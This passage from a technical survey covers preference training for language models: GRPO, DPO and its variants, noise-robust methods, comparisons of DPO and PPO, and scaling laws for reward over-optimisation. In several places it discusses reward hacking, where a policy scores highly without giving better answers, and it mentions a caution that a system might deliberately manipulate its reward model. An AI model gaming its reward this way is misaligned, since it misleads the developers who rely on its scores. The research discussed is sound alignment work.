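GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes this for problems that a program marks right or wrong. If all or none of the answers are right, every advantage is zero and only the KL term has any effect. To avoid this, the paper collects answers with non-zero advantages and updates the policy only when there are enough for a full batch. Ties should also be common when a language model rates answers on a short scale of whole numbers.

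Reward models rarely give exact ties, but near-ties cause the opposite problem. If four answers score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, almost the same as in the first example. Dividing by the standard deviation has turned differences that may be pure error into a full-strength training signal. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that this amplification causes both unstable training and reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without giving better answers. The problem is especially relevant to reward models trained on noisy labels, which are least reliable on close pairs.

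*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares GRPO with a method close to expert iteration that uses the same prompts, group size and KL penalty. The other method discards failed answers and fine-tunes on the successful ones, whereas GRPO makes the failures less likely. The comparison can therefore show what is lost by discarding failures. Its rewards come from a program that checks the final answer, so it provides little evidence about learned preferences.

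### Which methods developers use now

By 2026, GRPO had become the usual choice. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) calls GRPO and its variants a standard part of training after pretraining. It lists three sources of reward: programs that verify answers, language models that judge them against a rubric, and reward models trained on preferences. Reward models remain attractive for open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer.

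A simulated judge can also replace the reward model entirely. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under 41 conditions. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored each one against a rubric. The prompts came from two preference datasets, but this stage of training didn't use their labels. With 128 answers per step and 1,000 steps, each condition needed about 128,000 judgements, and all 41 together needed more than five million. At AlpacaFarm's rates for human comparisons, that many judgements would have cost over $1.5 million.

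GRPO's popularity doesn't prove that it produces better models from preference data. According to DeepSeek's report, it brought DeepSeek-V3 closer to human preferences, and the 2025 review says it can match PPO at lower cost. But a fair test would require training the same starting model with both methods on the same reward model. AlpacaFarm's published ranking doesn't include GRPO.

The older methods are still in use. Malik and colleagues used PPO in 2025. Beirami and colleagues describe best-of-n as popular and strong, and cite several papers from 2024 and 2025 on training a model to reproduce its results with a single sample. This training has the same goal as expert iteration but uses more elaborate losses.

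Training now often combines preference rewards with other kinds of reward. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon recipe that starts with supervised fine-tuning, moves to reinforcement learning on mathematics and code with rewards that are hard to cheat, and ends with training on a preference reward. The researchers chose this order to limit how long the policy trains against a reward it can exploit.

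In that final stage, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, which a language model judges, rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on difficult prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. Its score on Seal-0, a test of web search, fell from 54.0 to 51.4. Training on a preference reward should raise scores from a judge of preferences, so the size of the gains is more surprising than the gains themselves. The drop on Seal-0 is small and could be due to chance, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their ordering of the stages doesn't protect earlier gains, because every stage updates the same weights.

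## Training directly on preference pairs

Expert iteration, Quark and PPO all need a reward model to score the policy's new answers. A developer can also train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. AlpacaFarm includes three such methods: binary FeedME, reward conditioning and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

### Imitating winners and tagging answers

*Binary FeedME* continues supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair and discards the other, so the model can't learn what made the preferred answer better. If both answers to the question about causes of stress begin with the same phrase, training reinforces that phrase as much as the explanations that led to the preference.

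The preferred answers also contain little that is new to the model, because the SFT model wrote them. Keeping the better of two answers is best-of-n sampling with n = 2, which moves the policy by at most ln 2 − ½, or 0.19 nats. The distance is smaller when a quarter of the labels are reversed. For expert iteration with 16 answers per instruction, the target policy is up to 1.84 nats away.

*Reward conditioning* trains the model on both answers, each preceded by a tag marking it as preferred or rejected. In use, the model is given the "preferred" tag and continues with the kind of answer that followed this tag in training. This method keeps the rejected answers but loses the pairing, since each tagged answer becomes a separate example. The tag depends on which answer the other was compared with, so a good answer can be tagged "rejected" and a poor one "preferred".

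Neither binary FeedME nor reward conditioning improved on the SFT model. With simulated labels and the simulated judge, Dubois and colleagues measured win rates against Davinci003 of 36.7 per cent for the SFT model, 36.6 for binary FeedME and 32.4 for reward conditioning. With human labels and human judges, the SFT model scored 44.3 per cent and binary FeedME 37.9. The researchers suggest that learning a reward model may be important. But DPO, which has no separate reward model, matched PPO in simulation, at 46.8 per cent. They report no human evaluation of DPO. A simpler explanation is that the other two methods never compare the answers in a pair, whereas DPO does so in every update.

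### Deriving DPO

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive a loss for preference pairs in four steps. They start from the objective that PPO maximises, the average of r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)) over answers from the policy.

1. *Find the best policy.* Define

   π\*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

   where Z(x), the sum of π_SFT(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some algebra turns the objective into β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy.

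2. *Solve for the reward.* Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

   r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

   Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it covers every text the model could write.

3. *Subtract within a pair.* The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers share the same prompt and therefore the same Z(x), which cancels.

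4. *Train the policy.* Put this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy being trained, π, in place of π\*:

   L = −ln σ(β [ln(π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x)) − ln(π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x))]).

To illustrate the first step, suppose the SFT model is equally likely to give either of two answers, their rewards differ by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The best policy makes the better answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If these are the only answers, their probabilities are about 88 and 12 per cent.

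DPO in a sense still fits a reward model. It scores an answer as β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the SFT model's, so fitting the scores to the preference labels also trains the policy. Training uses only the probabilities of answers already in the dataset, so it needs no sampling or value model.

### One update

Suppose that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The policy's implicit reward gives the observed label a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.622, and the loss is −ln 0.622 = 0.474.

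The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both with a weight of β × (1 − 0.622), or 0.038. As in the reward model's loss, the factor in brackets is the probability assigned to the wrong outcome. This factor starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy and the SFT model are then identical. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the factor would be 0.622. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

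The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so it can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the log-ratios move from +2 and −3 to −1 and −9, the margin grows to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.371, but the preferred answer goes from 7.4 times as likely as under the SFT model to 0.37 times as likely. This can happen when the two answers are similar, because an update that lowers the probability of one also tends to lower that of the other.

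The lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate this with three possible answers. The SFT model produces the first two with probability 0.5 each and never produces the third. In the only preference pair, the first answer is preferred to the second. A policy that produces the first answer with probability 0.1, the second with probability 0 and the third with probability 0.9 has the lowest possible DPO loss. PPO can't learn this policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

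The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a real language model gives every possible answer some probability. In that case, any policy with the lowest DPO loss is also the best PPO policy for some reward function that fits the labels equally well. The practical difference is that PPO samples new answers during training and applies the penalty to them, while DPO computes its loss only on answers in the dataset. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23.

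### Variants and the assumptions they change

Several later methods replace only the outer function of the DPO loss. Let z be β times the gap between the log-ratios, which is 0.5 in the worked update.

| Method | Loss or reward | Assumption it changes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −ln σ(z) | |
| IPO | (z − ½)² | Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | A wider margin is always better |
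| KTO | A separate loss for each answer | Labels come in pairs |
| SimPO | Reward based on log-probability per token | The SFT model is the point of comparison |

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the reward with the probability that an answer beats another one drawn from a fixed policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that without a separate reward model, DPO loses a source of regularisation and may settle on one answer per prompt. If every label on a pair favours the same answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' log-ratios grows. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that a preference probability, by contrast, is bounded and can't overwhelm the KL term. For β = 0.1, the IPO loss is zero when the gap is exactly 5. The pair in the worked update already has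 this gap, so IPO would keep it the same while DPO would continue to widen it.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a model can fit IPO's fixed target perfectly and still give the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. The target is the SFT model's log-ratio between the two answers plus a constant. If the constant is 5 and the rejected answer is e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely as the preferred one under the SFT model, it is still e³ (about 20) times as likely after a perfect fit.

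Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes KTO as maximising a utility function from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. The method suits data such as thumbs-up ratings, where nobody compared two answers.

SimPO drops the SFT model from the loss and divides an answer's log-probability by its length. DPO sums its log-ratio over tokens, so many small changes can add up to a large value in a long answer. Averaging removes that effect, but without the SFT model, the reward doesn't measure how far the policy has drifted from that model.

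### What flipped labels do to DPO

As with a reward model, a flipped label has the largest effect on training where the policy has already learned the right preference. At a margin of 2, one flipped label cancels about seven correct ones on similar pairs. With 25 per cent of labels flipped, the margin settles at the same limit as before, ln 3, unless the policy trains long enough to memorise individual pairs.

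Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse the early phase of training, before much memorisation takes place. They model prompts as two clusters of points on a sphere, with opposite preferences between the same two one-token answers. The model ranks answers to new prompts almost perfectly as long as the flip rate stays below one half by a margin proportional to

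((2 + γ)/γ) √(ln N / N),

where N is the number of pairs and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. Going from 500 to 10,000 pairs reduces the square root from 0.11 to 0.03. So when preferences are clear-cut, enough data can compensate for many random flips, and the same result covers IPO and SLiC. Loose or overlapping clusters need far more data. The theorem concerns only how well the model ranks given answers, and with one-token answers it can't tell us much about the quality of a long text.

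An experiment also suggests that more data can make up for noisy labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations for 500 labelled pairs, then used it to label up to 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF, its labels matched the original ones only 57 to 62 per cent of the time, but training on them still consistently beat training on just the 500 original labels. Galatolo and Beloucif add that preference methods, including DPO, IPO and KTO, differ substantially in how well they tolerate such noise.

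### PORT and token weights

Most noise-robust versions of DPO work on whole pairs. One, cDPO, treats every label as somewhat uncertain, so the policy stops widening the margin once it reaches a moderate value. Another, rDPO, corrects the loss for a known rate of flipped labels. Filtering methods leave out suspicious pairs.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, argue that a wrong label doesn't make every word of an answer equally misleading, and they give each token position its own weight. PORT ranks all the token probabilities in a batch from 0 to 1. At each position, it compares the rank of the rejected answer's token, F_l, with that of the preferred answer's token, F_w, and sets the weight to

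w = 1.5 e^(−0.3 (F_l − F_w)).

If the policy finds the rejected token unexpectedly probable, PORT treats this as a sign of a wrong label and reduces the weight. (The paper's overview diagram gives the exponent the opposite sign, but the equation is the version that fits the explanation.)

Zhu and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the labels in AlpacaFarm's data and trained two models with each method. They used a large reward model to compute the gold score, which they shifted so that the starting model averages zero. They used a GPT model to judge win rates.

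| Method | Llama 2 7B: gold score | Llama 2 7B: win rate | Qwen3 4B: gold score | Qwen3 4B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.66 | 56.8% | 2.18 | 46.3% |
| cDPO | 3.18 | 60.5% | 2.38 | 46.9% |
| rDPO | 3.30 | 62.1% | 2.60 | 50.4% |
| SamS (filtering) | 3.68 | 64.8% | 2.84 | 53.8% |
| PORT | 3.82 | 67.6% | 2.98 | 53.6% |

PORT's win rate was 10.8 points higher than DPO's with Llama 2 and 7.3 points higher with Qwen3. Its advantage over SamS is much less certain. With Llama 2, PORT led SamS by 2.8 points, but its results had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over three runs. With Qwen3, SamS was slightly ahead.

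The gain may not come from finding misleading tokens. Since ranks lie between 0 and 1, the weights range from 1.11 to 2.02. Every token therefore counts for more than in ordinary DPO, and the common factor of 1.5 acts like a larger β, which could help by itself. PORT also compares tokens that share a position, although the tenth word of one answer usually has nothing to do with the tenth word of another. The quantity it uses only roughly approximates the one in the theory, and the correlation between them is 0.45.

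On Anthropic's HH dataset, too, much of PORT's advantage over DPO may have little to do with the added flips, though the dataset has errors of its own. When the flip rate rose from 20 to 40 per cent, DPO's win rate fell from 59.3 to 53.4 and PORT's from 68.5 to 65.9. PORT was already 9.2 points ahead at the lowest flip rate, and doubling the rate widened its lead only to 12.5. At 30 per cent flips, DPO and PORT have the same win rates on this dataset as on AlpacaFarm, 56.8 and 67.6, while most other methods' figures differ. This may be a coincidence, but it would be worth rerunning the published code before relying on the exact numbers.

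### PLC-DPO and reversing suspicious labels

A pair with a flipped label still contains useful information if the training method can detect the error. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) therefore divides each pair's influence among three possibilities: the label is correct, the label is flipped, or the two responses are too close to rank. The first uses the ordinary DPO loss, the second uses the loss for the reversed label, and the third uses a loss that discourages a large margin in either direction.

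The method weighs each possibility by comparing the policy's current margin on the pair with a running average over recent pairs. A margin far above average supports the label, and one far below average counts against it. Margins are not very informative early on, so training starts with plain DPO and gradually adds the corrections, which are strongest where one possibility is clearly more likely.

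Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with five other robust methods across 57 combinations of training dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 60.5 per cent, and the next-best method averaged 55.5 per cent. In its worst combination, PLC-DPO won only 41.2 per cent of comparisons, so replacing DPO with it won't always improve results.

They also reversed some of UltraFeedback's labels and compared models trained on the altered labels with a DPO model trained on the original labels. The table shows win rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

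| Share of labels flipped | PLC-DPO | ROPO (filtering) | Dr.DPO (reweighting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.9% | 55.6% | 51.3% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 55.0% | 46.3% |
| 20% | 71.3% | 65.0% | 43.1% |
| 30% | 61.9% | 56.9% | 33.8% |

PLC-DPO trained with 30 per cent of labels flipped still beat DPO trained on the original labels. But each figure comes from a single training run and 80 prompts, which gives a standard error of about five points. That error is as large as the gap between PLC-DPO and ROPO at the highest flip rate, and it may explain why PLC-DPO appears to do best with 20 per cent of labels flipped.

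The results also depend on the judge, which in these tests was a reward model from the Skywork family. When Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the 7-billion-parameter models trained on unaltered labels, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO on those 80 prompts fell from 76.9 to 61.3 per cent. On 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO and ROPO were almost level, at 56.8 and 56.5 per cent.

Reversing labels seems to help. Without that option, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average win rate over four benchmarks fell from 59.0 to 51.6 per cent, while removing the option for close pairs lowered it by only 1.4 points. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, a flipped pair received a higher "flipped" weight than an unflipped one about 73 per cent of the time. This is well above chance but leaves many mistakes, and since the policy being trained also assesses the labels, it could reinforce an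 early error. Like the SelectiveRM filter for reward models, PLC-DPO can't detect a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

### Pairs from the current model and from others

Another weakness of DPO is that the pairs may not resemble what the policy writes. AlpacaFarm avoids this at the start of training by sampling both answers from the SFT model. Public datasets such as UltraFeedback contain answers from many other models, and teaching a policy to avoid a mistake it would never make has little effect. Even pairs from the SFT model become outdated as training changes the policy.

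*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's best policy as a function of the preferences, the reference model and the distribution from which the answers are sampled. Suppose two answers have Bradley–Terry rewards of 2 and 1. Against answers with a reward of 0, they win 88 and 73 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, IPO's best policy multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second by 4.5, compared with the SFT model. Against answers with a reward of −3, both win at least 98 per cent of the time, and the factor is only 1.1. Comparisons with very bad answers therefore do little to make the policy favour the better of two good ones.

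When other models wrote the dataset, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred answers before DPO, to bring it closer to the data. This step is the same training as binary FeedME.

Xu and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for helpfulness and safety. Their first SFT model, trained on Alpaca's examples, gave safe answers to 41.6 per cent of test prompts. DPO raised this to 55.4 per cent, or to 71.8 per cent when they first fine-tuned the model further on the dataset's safe answers. They then generated new answers with the model, labelled them with a reward model, ran DPO and repeated the cycle. After the second round, 99.7 per cent of answers were safe, about the same as with PPO.

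They attribute the improvement to the match between the model and its data. But the new rounds also replaced the original labels with those of a reward model, which may have been more consistent, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new answers. Removing pairs from the original data in which both answers were unsafe, and then those in which both were safe, also raised the safety rate from 71.8 to 95.8 per cent without any new answers. The iterated models remained clearly less helpful than the PPO model.

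*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) separates two features of training that such comparisons tend to mix: sampling from the current policy, and a negative gradient, which lowers the probability of poor answers. Both tend to concentrate the policy on a few good answers instead of spreading probability over everything in the data. PPO has both, while ordinary DPO has only the negative gradient. Repeated rounds of DPO add regular samples from the latest policy. Binary FeedME has no negative gradient and never refreshes its samples, which is consistent with its poor results in AlpacaFarm.

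### DPO compared with PPO

In Rafailov and colleagues' original tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Two studies from 2024 instead found that PPO performed better.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with PPO and with DPO, then had GPT-4 compare the answers. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42 per cent of cases and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs narrowed the gap to 36 per cent for PPO and 28 per cent for DPO. A separate reward model scored DPO at 0.611, repeated DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718, so repeating DPO closed a little over 60 per cent of the difference in score.

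The gap was far larger in competitive programming. On CodeContest, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2 per cent of test problems after SFT, 22.4 per cent after PPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless fragments of code. The algorithms weren't compared like for like, because PPO's reward came from testing the model's own programs, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset. But repeated DPO also did worse than SFT, at 3.2 per cent, so outdated data can't be the whole explanation.

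*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) controlled the data more strictly, training both methods from the same starting models on the same preference pairs. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. It also led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. These gains are modest for a method that needs a reward model, a value model and constant sampling.

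The studies disagree partly because some researchers tuned PPO better than others. On the easiest problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, Xu and colleagues' basic PPO lowered the success rate from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1, larger batches raised it to 42.3, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4. In dialogue, tuning hardly mattered, because even basic PPO scored 0.706, well above DPO.

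DPO's results also depend on its data. It does best when the starting model wrote the answer pairs and the task tolerates some drift, and worst when the answers came from another source and a single wrong token ruins the result, as in code. The choice of dataset can matter more than the choice of algorithm. When Djuhera and colleagues used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each of five public datasets, its average score over 14 benchmarks rose from 50.1 to between 50.2 and 54.0, depending on the dataset.

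AlpacaFarm gave DPO favourable conditions, with preference pairs from its own SFT model and simple, single-turn instructions, so DPO's tie with PPO isn't surprising. Each win rate also has a standard error of nearly two points, so a PPO advantage of three or four points, like the one on AlpacaEval 2, could easily have gone undetected.

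## When more optimisation makes answers worse

Preference training maximises an imperfect estimate of what people want. At first, answers with a higher learned reward are usually better. Beyond some point, the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

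Gao and colleagues' test questions include the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The small model gave the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, but the gold model, which stood in for people, gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Out of 30,000, the small model's top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Results for a single question vary erratically like this, so a decline becomes clear only in averages over many questions.

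### Why simulation suits the problem

Finding the point where answers start to get worse requires scoring many checkpoints of a model. At AlpacaFarm's price of $242 per checkpoint for human evaluation, scoring ten checkpoints for each of ten reward models would cost about $24,000. Each win rate would still have a standard error of nearly two percentage points, enough to hide a small decline. A gold reward model can score every checkpoint for little more than the cost of running it, and it gives an answer the same score every time.

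In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against proxy reward models of different sizes, first with best-of-n sampling and then with PPO. Only the proxy's scores guided the optimisation.

### Two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, and R the average gold score, shifted so that the SFT model scores zero. The curves that fitted best were

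R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The values of α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimisation improves the answers, and β determines how quickly that improvement wears off.

For best-of-n, the gold score R = αd − βd² peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. The peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. By the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, this corresponds to n ≈ 147.

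The curve is quite flat around its peak. With the same values, 16 samples already give a gold score of 0.90. The score falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per question. So best-of-n can waste a lot of computation, but with these values it would rarely make answers worse than the SFT model's.

For reinforcement learning, the derivative of the gold score is α − β ln d − β, which is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = e, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats. It returns to zero when d is e times its peak value, here a KL divergence of about 55 nats, which PPO can reach.

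Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the second law can't be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which has a finite slope there, but that version was worse at predicting results far from the starting point.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the gold scores followed the prediction. Most fitted curves don't face such a strict test, and the result makes it unlikely that the law was just a flexible curve fitted to data they had already seen.

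Larger reward models postponed the decline. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted all reward model sizes, and only β fell as the reward model grew. Small reductions in β have a large effect because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to about 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, though α and β changed less smoothly.

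Using a larger policy made little difference to overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes faster. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

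### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early would. At any given distance from the SFT model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score.

If this also holds with other training settings, which is uncertain, a penalty can prevent a decline but can't raise the peak.

PPO limits how much each update can change the model, which slows the drift only indirectly. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on drift, and Gao and colleagues don't know why.

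### Selection on noise

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores has a simple statistical cause. Suppose that

proxy = true reward + error,

and that the error has nothing to do with the true reward. An answer can then get a high proxy score by being good or by having a lucky error, so choosing the highest scores selects for both. If the true reward and the error both average zero and follow normal distributions, an answer with proxy score s has an expected true reward of

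s × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

If the true reward and the error have equal variances, an answer that scores 2 has an expected true reward of 1, so half of the apparent gain is real. If the error's variance is three times that of the true reward, only a quarter is real.

With this effect alone, optimisation improves the true reward by less than the proxy score suggests, but doesn't make it worse. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means a higher expected true reward. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed true rewards with independent errors that are either normal or confined to a very small range (where the formula is approximate). The gold scores in their experiments did fall, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed.

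Rare, large errors can make the true reward decline with more optimisation, even when the errors are completely random. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward exactly, except that one answer in 1,000 gets 10 extra points at random. If true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the answer with the highest proxy score has an average true reward of about 1.5 when chosen from 10 answers and about 2.3 when chosen from 100. With 1,000 answers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one has the bonus, in which case an answer with the bonus is selected whatever its quality, and the average true reward drops to about 1.4.

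Gao and colleagues suspect instead that the reward model extrapolates badly. In the training pairs, longer answers may always be better, so the reward model learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in those pairs, and the extra length no longer improves them. The researchers had seen models trained in the InstructGPT setting give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

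They suggest that selection on noise reduces α and that bad extrapolation accounts for most of β, which would explain why β shrinks as reward models grow. This interpretation is sensible, but they didn't test it separately.

### AlpacaFarm's three curves

Dubois and colleagues tested whether over-optimisation also happens with human labels and whether their simulator reproduces it. They trained reward models on labels from crowdworkers, from the noisy pool of simulated annotators, and from a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. They increased the number of PPO steps and of samples in best-of-n and expert iteration, and plotted win rates against the average learned reward. People judged the models trained on human labels, the simulated pool without added noise judged those trained on its noisy labels, and the GPT-4 prompt judged those trained on its labels.

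With both human labels and the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates kept rising, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. People rated PPO higher, giving it a win rate of 55.1 per cent and best-of-1,024 only 50.7 per cent. A researcher who relied on that prompt would have picked the wrong method and trained for too long.

Unlike the single prompt, the noisy pool uses 13 annotators and flips a quarter of the labels. To separate the effects of these differences, Dubois and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with every combination of the two.

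| Annotator | Labels as given | With added flips |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | Win rate keeps rising | Win rate seems to fall eventually |
| Pool of 13 annotators | Win rate keeps rising | Clearest fall |

Flipping labels was the main cause of the decline. Using 13 annotators didn't cause a decline by itself but made it stronger when combined with flips. Dubois and colleagues compared flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 per cent. The decline generally became stronger with more flips, and 25 per cent was the lowest rate at which it appeared.

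### Whether noise explains the decline

Dubois and colleagues propose that inconsistent labels contribute to over-optimisation with human feedback by making the reward model worse. The simulator gives a similar curve, but they chose its flip rate because it produced a decline, so the curve is weak support for this explanation.

Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall with labels that contained no random errors, so noise isn't necessary for a decline. Their proxies were smaller than the gold model and couldn't copy it perfectly, which may have been enough to cause one. AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt might also have led to a decline beyond n = 1,024 or with more training.

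The amount of noise doesn't fit this explanation well either. By the earlier estimate, flipping about 12 per cent of the pool's labels would match crowdworkers' variability. Assuming the flip-rate comparison used the pool's labels, a rate of 17.5 per cent should then have been more than enough to produce a decline, but it produced no visible decline. If human labels cause a decline with less random error than that, something else about them must contribute. Crowdworkers might make the same mistakes on the same kinds of answer, or their preferences might be harder to learn than GPT-4's.

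Answer length also changed in opposite directions. With human labels, the average length after PPO fell from 683 characters at 40 steps to 624 at 80 and 496 at 200, well past the peak. With simulated labels, it grew from 638 characters at 20 steps to 863 at 80. The two runs used different KL penalties, which may account for some of the difference. Still, models with similar win-rate curves can evidently get worse in different ways.

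Another possibility is that the flips matter only because they remove information. For detecting a preference, 10,000 labels with 25 per cent flipped are as informative as roughly 2,500 clean ones. At 17.5 per cent the equivalent is about 4,200, and at 35 per cent about 900. The decline therefore appeared as the effective amount of data approached the 2,000 or so comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn much at all. This is only suggestive, because the two set-ups differ so much. A test would need 2,500 clean labels from the pool, which would cost $30 at AlpacaFarm's prices. If they produced the same decline, a shortage of data would be enough to explain it.

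Testing the explanation with human labels would cost more. A researcher could collect three labels for each training pair and train one reward model on the majority votes and another on single labels. If random inconsistency causes the decline, the decline should come later with the model trained on majority votes. The labels would cost about $9,000 instead of $3,000.

Simulated preferences that imitate the human curve may be good enough for choosing between PPO and best-of-n. Using them to test methods meant to cope with noisy labels is riskier, because human errors may follow patterns that randomly flipped labels lack.

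### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct methods such as DPO also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models from the open Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β (here the strength of the pull towards the SFT model) and three model sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset.

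Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the SFT model. When β was small, many runs peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more robust. IPO deteriorated less than DPO and SLiC, as expected from its fixed target for the margin.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of their best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but are not enough to determine which formula describes it.

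Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate, so developers couldn't use these training statistics to detect the decline. Adding a length correction changed the curves but didn't remove the decline. Developers therefore have to judge sample answers from several checkpoints, as with PPO.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss leaving much of the policy undetermined. As in the earlier example with three possible answers, a policy can reach the lowest DPO loss while putting most of its probability on an answer that nobody has judged. This can also happen when a dataset contains the same pair twice with opposite labels, and noisy labels create conflicts like this between similar pairs. In a toy experiment with a small network and one preference pair, all three methods shifted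 probability to sequences outside the data.

### Combining several reward models

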